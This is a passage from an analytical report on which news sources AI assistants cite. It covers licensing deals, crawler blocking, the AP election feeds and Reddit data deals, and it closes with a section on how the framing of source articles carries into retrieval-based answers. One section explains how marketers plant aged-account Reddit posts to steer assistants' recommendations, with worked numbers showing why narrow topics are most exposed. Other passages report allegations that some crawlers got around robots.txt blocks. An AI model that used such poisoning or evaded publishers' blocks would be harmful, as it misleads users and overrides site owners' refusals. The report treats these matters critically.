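The same calculation with the percentage of answers gives 58 ÷ 53, or about 1.1. The two measures point in opposite directions, probably because ChatGPT spread its links over more outlets. With only 100 questions, the gap between 58% and 53% could easily be chance. IPPR's figures therefore give no sign that the contract led ChatGPT to cite the Guardian more than Gemini did.

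### Open access, blocking and popularity

Payment is only one possible cause of a high citation share. A site may also be cited often because crawlers can read it easily, because its strongest competitors have blocked crawlers, or because it is unusually good or popular.

The Guardian's website has no paywall, so any crawler the paper allows can read whole articles. The Telegraph keeps most of its articles behind a paywall and appeared in only 4% of ChatGPT's answers. But open access can't be enough to get a paper cited often, because the Sun and the Daily Mail are mostly free to read and appeared even less. They may block OpenAI's crawler, or ChatGPT may rank tabloids low. Among British publishers, the Financial Times is the most likely to have been cited more because of a licence. It has a strict paywall and an OpenAI contract, and it was among ChatGPT's four most-cited news sources. The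 contract is the obvious way for ChatGPT to obtain those articles, although IPPR's count doesn't show whether it read them in full.

Blocking has a much clearer effect. The BBC appeared in none of Gemini's answers but in more than half of the AI Overviews, although Google runs both. At the time, a publisher could withdraw from Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but could not do the same with AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC had blocked its crawler through robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. The internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and that its agreements with outside crawling firms now require them to do the same.

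A block also raises the citation shares of everyone who stays. Suppose the BBC had been open to ChatGPT and had taken the same share of news links as on Perplexity (31%) or AI Overviews (41%), while all other outlets lost links in proportion. The Guardian's share would have fallen from 27% to somewhere between these two figures:

27% × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 19%

27% × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 16%

On this estimate, the BBC's absence accounts for 8 to 11 of the Guardian's 27 percentage points. If the BBC had been present, the Guardian might have lost more than a proportional share, since the two cover many of the same stories.

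In Canada, a well-known national outlet appears to dominate the sources AI models name, even without a licence. The Media Ecosystem Observatory noted in March 2026 that no Canadian news organisation had a deal comparable to the American and British ones, and that the major publishers were suing instead. When models named an outlet as the source of a claim, CBC News, the free public broadcaster, received 238 of 761 mentions, or 31%, while the Toronto Star received 10. IPPR's average for the top outlet on each tool was 34%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the Canadian models had search switched off and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, made 95% of the mentions.

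Another Canadian result fits a licence effect better. With search on and no request for sources, OpenAI's model linked to Canadian news sites in 29% of its answers, compared with 45% for Grok, 66% for Claude and 69% for Gemini. A low rate would be expected if the model favoured OpenAI's publishing partners, because OpenAI had none in Canada. But Canadian publishers that are in court with OpenAI may also block its crawler, which would lower the rate too.

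### BBC reporting without the BBC

Blocking removes a publisher's links, but its reporting can still reach users through other outlets. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. The questions came directly from same-day reports by six BBC services in six languages, over 14 days in February 2026. All models could search the web, and the prompt asked them to cite their sources.

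Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Gemini's rate is hard to compare because its links were redirects whose destinations the researchers could not retrieve automatically.

The researchers think Grok's higher rate may reflect more permissive crawling rather than better search. They cite a report by the security firm DataDome that asking Grok once to open a page produced 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none identified as coming from Grok. If they are right, Grok's BBC citations don't depend on payment or permission. A publisher can therefore have a high citation share because an assistant ignored its refusal, not only because it signed a contract.

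Claude and GPT-5 hardly ever cited the BBC but still answered 90.4% and 85.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 95.0% for Grok. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points when the researchers switched search off, so the information came largely from other sites. The Media Ecosystem Observatory found a similar pattern with paywalls in Canada. Assistants covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled outlets in 64% of cases and that of free outlets in 70%, mostly by finding the story elsewhere. For widely reported facts, then, a licence affects which publishers an assistant credits more than it affects the facts the assistant gives.

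Local stories are different because fewer outlets carry them, and when only one outlet reports a fact, access to its text can change the answer. All six models did worst on the Hindi questions, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89 to 91% for the other services. They often relied on English sources that gave different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the models took a figure of 10 to 12% from English maritime reports.

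### Counts by firms that sell publicity tools

The largest counts of citations come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. OtterlyAI sells software that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, and PressRanger sells a tool for finding and pitching journalists. Their customers want to know which publications to approach, and a finding that licences matter makes PressRanger's list of deals more valuable. But their method is fairly transparent, and they report several results that count against the idea that licences alone explain citations.

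OtterlyAI and PressRanger analysed 129.3 million citations made by seven platforms in June 2026 and matched them with 91 licensing deals covering 314 websites. They divided each group's citations by the number of its news pages cited at least once. The table compares publishers licensed by each platform's owner with publishers that had no deal.

| Platform | Citations per cited page for the owner's licensed publishers |
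|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more (10.2 against 6.9) |
| Google AI Overviews | Slightly fewer |
| Google AI Mode and Gemini | No advantage |
| Perplexity | About the same |
| Microsoft Copilot | More, but partners of OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Perplexity also get 61 to 85% more |
| Claude | No owner's deals to compare; publishers with any company's licence do no better |

Publishers that signed with OpenAI get 48% more citations per page on ChatGPT and 46% more across all seven platforms combined (10.7 against 7.3). OpenAI's contract cannot directly affect how Google or Perplexity ranks pages, so the similar figures suggest that OpenAI signed publishers whose pages AI tools cite often anyway, rather than that signing led to more citations.

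The combined figure includes ChatGPT, which might make the two numbers more alike than they should be. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of citations to OpenAI's partners and 32.4% of citations to unlicensed publishers. If these shares cover the same news pages, ChatGPT can be removed from the combined averages. OpenAI's partners then have about 11.5 citations per page on the other six platforms and unlicensed publishers about 7.5, an advantage of roughly 50% for the partners. On this measure, OpenAI's partners do no better on ChatGPT than elsewhere.

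OtterlyAI and PressRanger nevertheless conclude that OpenAI rewards its partners, and their best evidence is a smaller group. Publishers that signed with OpenAI and nobody else received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but only 45% more on the other platforms:

2.12 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.46

Their advantage on ChatGPT is almost 50% larger than their general popularity would predict. This is a much better comparison because it compares the same publishers across platforms. But if the average for all OpenAI partners is 48% and those with no other deal average 112%, partners that also signed with other companies must average less than 48%, even though they have OpenAI licences too. So either the contracts differ a lot or something else about the OpenAI-only publishers, such as their subjects, suits ChatGPT.

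Lists of the best products, buying guides, money advice and product reviews made up 58.8% of the citations of licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up only 5.1%. The most-cited pages included software reviews on TechRadar and insurance guides on Forbes Advisor. The 48% figure is therefore mainly a finding about consumer advice, and is little evidence of whether a licence affects an answer about an election.

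BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* is more sceptical that partnerships lead to citations. BuzzStream sells software for contacting journalists and websites, and it advises its customers to focus on good stories rather than licensed publishers. It examined about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google tools. OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also made up seven of the ten most-cited news sites across all four tools, so BuzzStream sees more correlation than causation. It does not report how often Google's tools cite those same partners, which would be the obvious test.

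BuzzStream found that the Associated Press, the only Google partner it counted, received 0.77% of the news citations on Google's tools and none on Gemini, although Google had announced a real-time feed from the agency for Gemini. BuzzStream suggests that such deals mostly provide training data, which would not produce links, but that can't fully explain the result because Google meant this feed for current answers. Gemini may have used the agency's text without linking to it, or the sample may have contained few questions for which the feed was useful.

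TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, measured clicks instead of citations. It found that publishers with OpenAI deals had a click-through rate from ChatGPT almost seven times that of other publishers (Buttle, 2025, *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*). Buttle attributes this partly to large feature boxes that ChatGPT shows for partners. The gap is far greater than any difference in citations, which would make sense if the deals mainly affect how ChatGPT displays publishers' work. However, TollBit benefits if publishers believe that deals pay off, and the publishers with OpenAI deals are mostly famous titles that people might click on more anyway.

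### Concentration and political leaning

Academic data free of such commercial interests point to a similar pattern. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 24,000 conversations from a website where people compare two AI search models' answers to the same question. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and involve 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the models' 366,087 citations, 9% were to news outlets.

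OpenAI's models drew on the fewest outlets. Their 20 most-cited sources received 67.3% of their news citations, compared with 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity. Yang also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all cited outlets receive equal numbers of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them. It was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity scored higher than Google despite its lower top-20 share because it cited many more outlets only once or twice.

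Several OpenAI partners stand out in Yang's list. Reuters, which OpenAI named as a partner when it launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models but only 1.5% from Perplexity's. The Associated Press received 12.2% from OpenAI's models, 2.0% from Google's and 0.9% from Perplexity's. The Financial Times, which has a strict paywall, received 7.0% from OpenAI's models. It did not reach the top 20 for Google or Perplexity, so its share was below 1% on both.

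The Guardian does not fit this pattern. It signed with OpenAI in February 2025 but received just 0.6% in the months that followed. Its much larger share in IPPR's test may reflect British questions, a different version of the search system or a feed that started late. Yang makes no claim about licences and says an observational study cannot pinpoint the causes of the pattern.

Yang measured each outlet's political leaning by the voter registrations of the American Twitter users who shared its links. For all three companies, centrist outlets received most of the news citations. Yang appears to have swapped the centre figures for Google and Perplexity in the text, since the shares add up to about 100% only when those two figures are exchanged, as in the table.

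| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The gap between left and right is large, but showing bias requires a comparison, such as with the leaning of all the relevant articles available to the search system. The score also reflects who shares an outlet, not what its articles say. As for licensing, OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations and cited the smallest share of left-leaning outlets, so relying on a few sources did not push them further left than their competitors, though it did leave them citing almost no right-leaning outlets.

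Users are unlikely to correct such a pattern. In 1,534 comparisons between answers that both cited news, people tended to prefer the longer answer, and neither the political leaning nor the quality of the sources had a statistically significant effect on their choice.

### A design that would isolate payment

The before-and-after comparison for the end of Axel Springer's contract would also work for new signings. Researchers would track the same outlets on an assistant that pays them and on one that does not, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, a group of newspapers signs with Assistant A but not with Assistant B, and researchers ask each assistant 1,000 news questions before and after the signing.

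| Answers citing the newspapers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, which signs them | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Assistant B, which does not | 18% | 21% | +3 points |

estimated effect of the contract = 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points

Looking only at Assistant A's change would give an effect of 10 points, and comparing the assistants only after the signing would give 9. Subtracting B's change removes anything that affected both assistants equally, such as the newspapers publishing better work that year or a popular competitor blocking both companies' crawlers. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the effect is probably real but could be from 2 to 12 points. With 100 questions per cell, as in IPPR's test, the margin would be about 16 points, which is too wide to show whether there was an effect.

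The method fails if Assistant A changed in another way at the same time, such as by citing all newspapers more. Researchers can check this with similar newspapers that signed with neither company. If the percentage of answers citing those papers rose from 22% to 24% on A and stayed at 20% on B, the contract's effect would be closer to 5 points than 7. The check should use the percentage of answers rather than the share of links, because one answer can cite both groups. Even so, the newly licensed papers may crowd out the unsigned ones, so researchers should not simply add a fall in the unsigned papers' figure to the estimate.

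The evidence would be much stronger if publishers signed on different dates, because an update to the assistant might coincide with one signing, but updates are far less likely to coincide with each of ten. OtterlyAI and PressRanger mention a change in ChatGPT's citation behaviour on 8 August 2026, and IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026) warns that sourcing can change overnight. The newspapers should also follow similar trends on both assistants for some months before the signings. Otherwise, the change on B is weak evidence of what would have happened on A.

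As with Axel Springer, researchers would also have to separate preference from access, which they could do by focusing on articles that both assistants could already read in full before the deal was signed.

The comparison assistant's developer can pay some publishers, as long as it does not pay the newspapers in the study. Assistants whose developers pay no publishers are getting harder to find. Google was a reasonable candidate in 2025, but The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes payments that depend on how much a publisher's content contributes to AI answers. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has been quietly expanding the scheme.

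*Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha signed with OpenAI shortly after announcing a deal with Google, so neither company's assistant can serve as the unpaid comparison for the other. Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express, is a better case for comparison. It signed a usage-based deal in 2026 for Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant, and researchers could compare Alexa with an assistant whose maker has no contract with Reach. Researchers could also use the deal to test whether payment by use leads an AI company to cite a publisher less.

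For most licensing deals, nobody outside the companies has data from before the deal. Researchers cannot know which publishers will sign next, so they would have to track a large set of outlets, including many that never sign. Every week, they would have to put the same kinds of questions to several assistants, and record which outlets are cited and which crawlers each outlet blocks. According to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026), a single standard instruction is to replace the separate commands publishers now need for each crawler. If many publishers start using it in the same month, the citation shares of those that still allow crawling will rise on every assistant that obeys it, whether or not anyone has paid them.

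## Two live feeds: Associated Press election results and Reddit posts

Besides newspaper articles, AI companies pay for live feeds, such as the vote counts that the Associated Press (AP) compiles on election night and the posts that people write on Reddit. The AP's feed gives the agency influence over what AI assistants say. Its staff check the counts, and it corrects errors under its own name. Reddit sells posts by millions of people, most of them using pseudonyms, and does not check whether the posts are true, so its feed gives influence to anyone with a Reddit account.

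### Voting information and election data for Claude

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used two suppliers for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The non-profit Democracy Works provided practical voting information. It collects this from state and local election offices, then reviews and standardises it, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). Anthropic planned to let users ask Claude, from late October, where to vote or what identification to bring, and get an answer for their own state. Questions about registration, polling places or dates would also bring up a banner linking to TurboVote, Democracy Works' service for voters. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that the sample banner warned users that Claude's own information might be out of date.

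The AP's part is less well documented. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) summarises an Adweek report that Anthropic and the AP signed a licensing deal just before the election. Adweek relied on two unnamed people familiar with the deal, and neither company confirmed it or disclosed the price. On election night, Claude answered requests for polling data with current figures and named the AP as their source. The deal was reportedly the first time Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for content. In August, media executives had said that Anthropic regarded its use of publishers' work as fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and did not plan to license it.

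"Polling data" could mean running vote counts or a survey of how different groups voted. Ehsan points out that the report does not mention results, the AP's archive or race calls (its declarations that a candidate has won). Vote counts, surveys and race calls depend to different degrees on the supplier's judgement. A vote count can soon be checked against county records. A survey estimate depends on whom the pollsters reached and how they weighted the answers, and the AP often calls a race long before the count is complete. Claude may have had another source for results, because Anthropic had said in October that it would retrieve the latest official tally. If it did, Claude could have compared the AP's figures with the official ones.

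ChatGPT used the same two suppliers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes live AP vote counts for the United States and Brazil, and voting information from Democracy Works with links to official sources. It says election officials remain the authority on certified results. The AP says it will provide counts for national, state and local races in major American cities through the 2028 general election, according to its announcement, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). Perplexity built an election page from AP and Democracy Works data in 2024, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026.

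Google announced a real-time AP feed for Gemini in January 2025. Digiday lists the deal as Google's first licence for AI content. EMARKETER's *Google partners with Associated Press to strengthen Gemini's real-time data* reported that Google did not specify whether Gemini would credit the AP or link to its articles. This may be one reason BuzzStream found no AP citations on Gemini. By contrast, *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024) reported that Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, would cite and link to Reuters stories when US users asked about the news. It was unclear whether Meta could also train its models on those stories.

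### What people asked, and how well the feeds served them

In a random sample of 250,000 US conversations on Claude.ai from the last full week of September, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day, those shares were about 10% and more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

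The share of conversations about elections therefore rose about tenfold. That gain of at least 4.5 percentage points is enough to account for the whole rise in political conversations. People ask about elections most on the day when vote counts are least complete, so an error in an election feed could reach many people before anyone corrects it.

Most users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. For judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Vote counts and polling-place data don't help with that decision, so Claude has to rely on its training and the web pages it finds, which may be few for an obscure judicial race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a warning that AI tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have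 begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. The licensed feeds therefore protect facts about the voting process better than the facts people use to choose a candidate.

Anthropic concluded in its review that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse remained rare. Because the company was judging its own product, an outside test of Claude's election-night answers against certified results would be stronger evidence.

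Even an accurate feed helps only when the assistant consults it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test from the spring in which two earlier Claude models answered more than 600 questions about the midterms. One searched the web for 92% of the questions and the other for 95%. Each model therefore answered roughly 30 to 50 questions from its weights alone, which contain nothing about candidates who declared after its training ended.

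States United Democracy Center's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), published with Democracy Works in September, warns that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote are not always complete. Democracy Works supplies this kind of information to AI companies, so it has an interest in the finding. But omissions can do harm, since a voter who is told the deadline but not the identification requirement may be unable to vote.

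### When one supplier is enough

Relying on a single supplier is reasonable for vote counts because anyone can check them afterwards. Counties publish their totals and states certify them, so a false count would not last long. The AP's method is also well known: it collects totals from election offices and official websites, and its staff look for implausible changes before releasing the numbers. The AP publishes corrections, so customers can judge how often it makes mistakes and how quickly it fixes them.

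The AP also has strong commercial reasons to be accurate. It earned 82% of its 2023 revenue from licensing content, according to EMARKETER. MediaPost's *OpenAI, AP Political Data-Licensing Deal Signals Possible New Service* names both CNN and Fox News among the customers for the AP's vote counts, and the AP would soon lose some of them if its count favoured one party. The AP is advertising when it calls its count the "undisputed standard" for American elections, but few suppliers have customers with such different politics.

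These arguments are much weaker for the rest of what a news agency produces. No official will ever certify an explanation of why a party lost the suburbs. It is sensible for an assistant to take its vote totals from the AP alone, but if its political analysis also comes only from the AP, a single newsroom controls the framing.

The main danger of relying on a single supplier is that one error can appear in many places at once. The AP also supplies election data to Google and to Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on results. An assistant that receives a wrong total from the AP might search for confirmation and find the same number on CNN and Kalshi, because both got it from the AP.

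American television networks had this problem in 2000, when they all relied on data from Voter News Service, a consortium they owned with the AP. Early in the morning after the election, the consortium's figures overstated George W. Bush's lead in Florida, partly because an error in Volusia County had taken more than 16,000 votes from Al Gore. The networks declared within minutes of one another that Bush had won the state and the presidency, and they retracted the call before dawn. The AP, which also kept its own count, saw that Bush's lead was shrinking and did not call the state for him.

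In 2000 the AP was the second source that the networks lacked. AI companies that now rely on the AP need a different second source, such as the states' own results pages or Decision Desk HQ, which also collects results and calls races. Suppose the AP's feed gives a candidate 61,400 votes in a county and the county's website gives 64,100. The most likely explanation is that one updated first, so the assistant should give both figures with their times. If the gap remains an hour later, the assistant should warn users that one figure is probably wrong.

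A supplier also determines which races an assistant has checked results for. The AP's agreement with OpenAI covers local races in major American cities, so if a user asks about a small town's mayoral race, the assistant has to rely on whatever an ordinary web search finds. It may sound just as confident as it does when reporting AP results. It would be more honest to tell the user that no checked count is available for the town.

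The AP has faced accusations of using this kind of power for political ends. By the 1870s, most American newspapers got their distant news from the AP's regional associations, which sent it over the lines of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. The 1876 presidential election between the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden depended on disputed returns from a few states. William Henry Smith, who ran the Western Associated Press, was a close friend of Hayes and worked to get him elected. Democrats spoke of the "Hayessociated Press" and accused Western Union of showing their private telegrams to Hayes's side. Smith's letters to Hayes survive, and historians generally accept that he used his position to help his friend. The evidence about the telegrams is weaker, and it is doubtful that either affected the outcome, since a commission gave Hayes the disputed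 votes by eight to seven, along party lines. But a newspaper that distrusted the AP in 1876 had hardly any other way to get national news by telegraph, while an AI company today can at least read the official results itself.

### What Google and OpenAI buy from Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where people post under pseudonyms and vote one another's comments up or down. In February 2024, Google and Reddit announced a licensing agreement that gives Google live, structured access to posts through Reddit's Data API. Google can display the posts and train models on them. It pays $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*.

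OpenAI signed a similar agreement in May 2024. Foundation lists it as access to the same Data API. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was then a large shareholder in Reddit. The companies said that OpenAI's chief operating officer led the negotiations and that its independent directors approved the deal.

Before Reddit went public in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reddit pays none of this money to the people who write the posts or the volunteers who moderate the forums.

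The Google contract may end soon, since a three-year term would run out in early 2027. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described a sharp fall in Reddit's share price in July on reports that Reddit would not extend the contract. Insider Monkey was more cautious about whether Reddit would leave, but explained that it might because Google turns Reddit's discussions into answers that people read without visiting Reddit, which costs Reddit advertising revenue. If Reddit leaves, researchers could compare its citation share in Gemini before and after, as with the end of Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI.

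### A large fall in citations under an unchanged contract

Reddit's record on ChatGPT suggests that a contract guarantees a supplier very little. The marketing-software company Semrush tracked the sources of ChatGPT's answers for 13 weeks in 2025. In early August, close to 60% of the answers cited Reddit. By the middle of September, only about 10% did:

10% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.17

Reddit lost about five-sixths of its presence within weeks, although its agreement with OpenAI remained in place. Wikipedia's share also fell steeply in the same period, which suggests a general change in how ChatGPT found or chose its sources. One possible cause is that in September Google stopped letting outside programs request 100 search results at a time. If ChatGPT was getting some Reddit threads through services that copied Google's results, it would have received far fewer of them. OpenAI may also have decided to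 rely less on Reddit. Whatever the cause, Reddit's fall was much larger than any effect of licensing found in the German and British studies of news publishers.

Reddit threads may strongly influence ChatGPT's answers even when it doesn't cite them. According to Ahrefs, ChatGPT cites only about 2% of the threads it retrieves through its Reddit channel. Missing citations matter more for Reddit than for a newspaper, because a reader who can't see the thread can't notice, for example, that three enthusiastic comments came from accounts created the same week.

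### How planted posts get into a paid feed

A company can try to get an assistant to recommend its product without a contract with anyone. Its marketer can create a Reddit account, write harmless comments for a few weeks so the account looks normal, and then recommend the product in a thread where someone wants advice. Reddit delivers the comment through the Data API along with millions of genuine ones. When a user asks for advice, the assistant retrieves the thread and reports that people on Reddit recommend the product. The AI company paid for the feed and Reddit delivered it, so both kept to a lawful contract. Only the marketer, who paid neither of them, deceived anyone.

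In 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported on ReplyGuy, a marketing service that searched Reddit for relevant conversations and used AI to write replies mentioning a customer's product. At first, marketers posted such replies mainly to reach Reddit's readers and to benefit from Reddit threads' high ranking in Google's results. Marketing agencies now also sell posting on Reddit as a way for clients to appear in AI answers.

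Some people plant posts for fun. In October 2024, Londoners tired of tourists crowding their favourite restaurants began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain many of them considered mediocre, hoping that search engines and AI tools would send visitors there. Threads praising the chain soon ranked high in Google's search results. A post can also mislead AI tools when its author meant no harm. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, and journalists traced the advice to an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit.

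The cases show that planted or worthless posts can get through, but not how often they change an assistant's answers. That probably depends on how many genuine posts there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 comments recommend dehumidifiers for a damp cellar, and four of them name a certain brand. A marketer adds six more comments naming it:

before: 4 ÷ 40 = 10%

after: 10 ÷ 46 ≈ 22%

The brand's share more than doubles, and it may now be the one that most commenters recommend. If 400 of 4,000 comments had recommended the brand, the same six additions would raise its share from 10% to only 10.1%. Planted posts are therefore most dangerous on narrow subjects, where an assistant also needs Reddit most because no newspaper or laboratory has tested the products.

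A local election has the same weakness, because a campaign volunteer with several accounts could easily supply most of a town subreddit's discussion of a school-board candidate. Anyone can use the formatting that the Inquirer described, and it leaves the campaign's name on the page, but a volunteer posing as several neighbours hides where the praise comes from.

### Moderation after delivery

Reddit's defences against spam are automated filters, rules against fake votes, and volunteer moderators who know their subjects well. Users also vote down posts that sound like advertising. These defences catch a lot of crude spam but have trouble with well-written spam comments.

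Researchers at the University of Zurich demonstrated this in r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, the team used AI to write more than 1,700 comments without telling anyone, some in the voice of a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. Reddit's automated systems banned some of the team's accounts during the experiment, but the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. Reddit condemned the experiment, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, then announced that the site would do more to check that users are human. Such checks would stop automated accounts, but not marketers who type recommendations by hand.

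A live feed makes moderation harder because a comment can reach an AI company within minutes, while moderators may need hours or days to remove it. Reddit's terms require Data API users to delete posts that are no longer on the site. This works well for posts stored for retrieval but does little once a model has trained on them.

AI companies could reduce the problem by waiting before using new Reddit posts. A two-day delay would do little harm to answers about dehumidifiers, and it would give moderators time to act and users time to vote. But it would work badly for a question about whether a bank's app is down, because the newest posts are the most useful there. The assistant would therefore have to vary the delay by the kind of question.

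After the glue incident, Google said it had limited its use of user posts in answers where they could give misleading advice, and had improved its detection of humour and satire. The restriction is sensible, but it does not help with a plausible comment that praises an ordinary product.

Ending the contracts would not solve the problem either, because Reddit posts also reach assistants without a licence. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly taking posts without permission. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three companies that collect data from the web. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that the contents had appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If that is true, a marketer's post could reach Perplexity the same way. A paid feed may be safer, because it can include the age of an account, the votes on a comment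 and prompt notice when a comment is removed. A company that copies text from search results gets little of this information.

### Who answers for an error

When the AP publishes a wrong vote count, it is clearly responsible for the mistake. It has to correct the count, its customers can complain or leave, and anyone it defames can sue. An AI company that licenses the count is also paying for this accountability.

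Reddit sells posts without taking responsibility for whether they are true. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, courts generally do not treat a website as the publisher of what its users write. The author of a false comment is responsible for it in theory, but usually writes under a pseudonym. US consumer-protection rules require people to disclose that a company has paid them to recommend its product, but a regulator must identify them before it can enforce this. Reddit's moderators are volunteers who can delete a comment but have no duty to users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

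Reddit's feed is still more useful than the AP's for some purposes. Someone whose printer stopped working after an update will learn more from five other owners than from a news agency. The owners may also disagree in public, which lets a reader see that the matter is unsettled, whereas the AP's customers receive a single figure. But no editor has selected the posts, so the assistant's ranking step selects them. If it chooses three comments out of 300, the assistant's maker has made an editorial decision, even if no person there has read any of them.

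A gap in the AP feed can also leave an assistant relying on Reddit. A user may ask on election night who won the council race in a town too small for the AP's count. If the county has not yet updated its website, the only recent text may be a Reddit post announcing a winner. With no checked data to compare it with, the anonymous post alone determines the answer, unless the assistant tells the user that nobody has confirmed it.

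## How the framing of source articles carries over into answers

A news article can be accurate throughout and still favour one side through the facts it includes. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this slant reaches answers in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* Their dataset, PoliFrameQA, appeared in November 2026 and pairs each of 1,907 questions with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article about the same event. Most models given all three articles included roughly half or more of the slanted facts from each side in their answers.

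### Informational bias

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes lexical bias, which comes from loaded words, from informational bias, which comes from side details, background or speculation that sway readers' opinions of the people in a story. An editor can remove lexical bias by choosing milder words, but this doesn't remove informational bias, which lies in the choice of facts.

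In one example from 2019, Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox News added that several of the candidates were using petitions about the report to collect supporters' email addresses. In this context, the detail suggests that the candidates had selfish reasons for their demand, though it would be harmless in an article about campaign methods.

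Fan and colleagues compared how Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost each reported the same 100 events. Their annotators marked 1,727 biased passages, of which 1,249 (72%) were informational. Nearly half of the informational bias was inside quotations, so a reporter can slant an article by choosing whom to quote. When annotators disagreed about whether a detail was relevant or slanted, they checked the other two articles. If another outlet had included the detail, it was probably relevant. An assistant that has only one supplier's article can't make this comparison.

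The difference between wording and framing also matters to readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), an AI model replaced emotive words in headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC with milder synonyms. Republican readers trusted the new headlines no more than the originals. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives found the reframed versions more trustworthy and complete.

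### The North Carolina special election

Lai and colleagues illustrate the problem with the September 2019 special election for a US House seat in North Carolina. The Republican Dan Bishop beat the Democrat Dan McCready by two percentage points. The state had ordered a new election after finding evidence of an illegal absentee-ballot scheme in 2018 involving an operative hired by the previous Republican candidate. The question was how Bishop's association with President Trump influenced his victory, given the earlier controversies.

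The articles come from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of American news outlets and presents their reports side by side. The paper's printed excerpts match AllSides' *Illegal Ballot Harvesting Prompted Re-Do of North Carolina's 9th District Election*, a set from before the vote. Its question and answer fit a later set, AllSides' *Republican Dan Bishop Wins Special Election in North Carolina*, in which the three sides chose quite different facts:

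- The right-leaning article credited Trump with helping the Republicans keep the seat, and mentioned his rally for Bishop on the eve of the election.
- The left-leaning article recalled that Bishop had written the state's controversial "bathroom bill". It also described the fraud scandal and treated the narrow win as a warning to Republicans for 2020.
- The centre article gave the vote shares, and noted that Republicans had held the district since the 1960s and that McCready was a Marine veteran.

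The answer generated from all three sides stated that Trump had energised Republican support, and cited the rally as evidence. It mentioned the narrow margin and the earlier fraud. It omitted which party's campaign the fraud had served, the bathroom bill, and the party's long hold on the district, a history that makes a two-point win look weaker. The rally took place, but its effect on the result is an interpretation. The question presupposed that the association with Trump had mattered, which encouraged this interpretation.

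### From articles to single facts

The AllSides texts are excerpts averaging 87 words. OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each set of three excerpts and checked that each excerpt alone contained enough to answer it. This check removed 38% of the original 3,066 sets. GPT-4o-mini then answered each remaining question once from each excerpt, and Google's model Gemma 3 split these reference answers into single facts.

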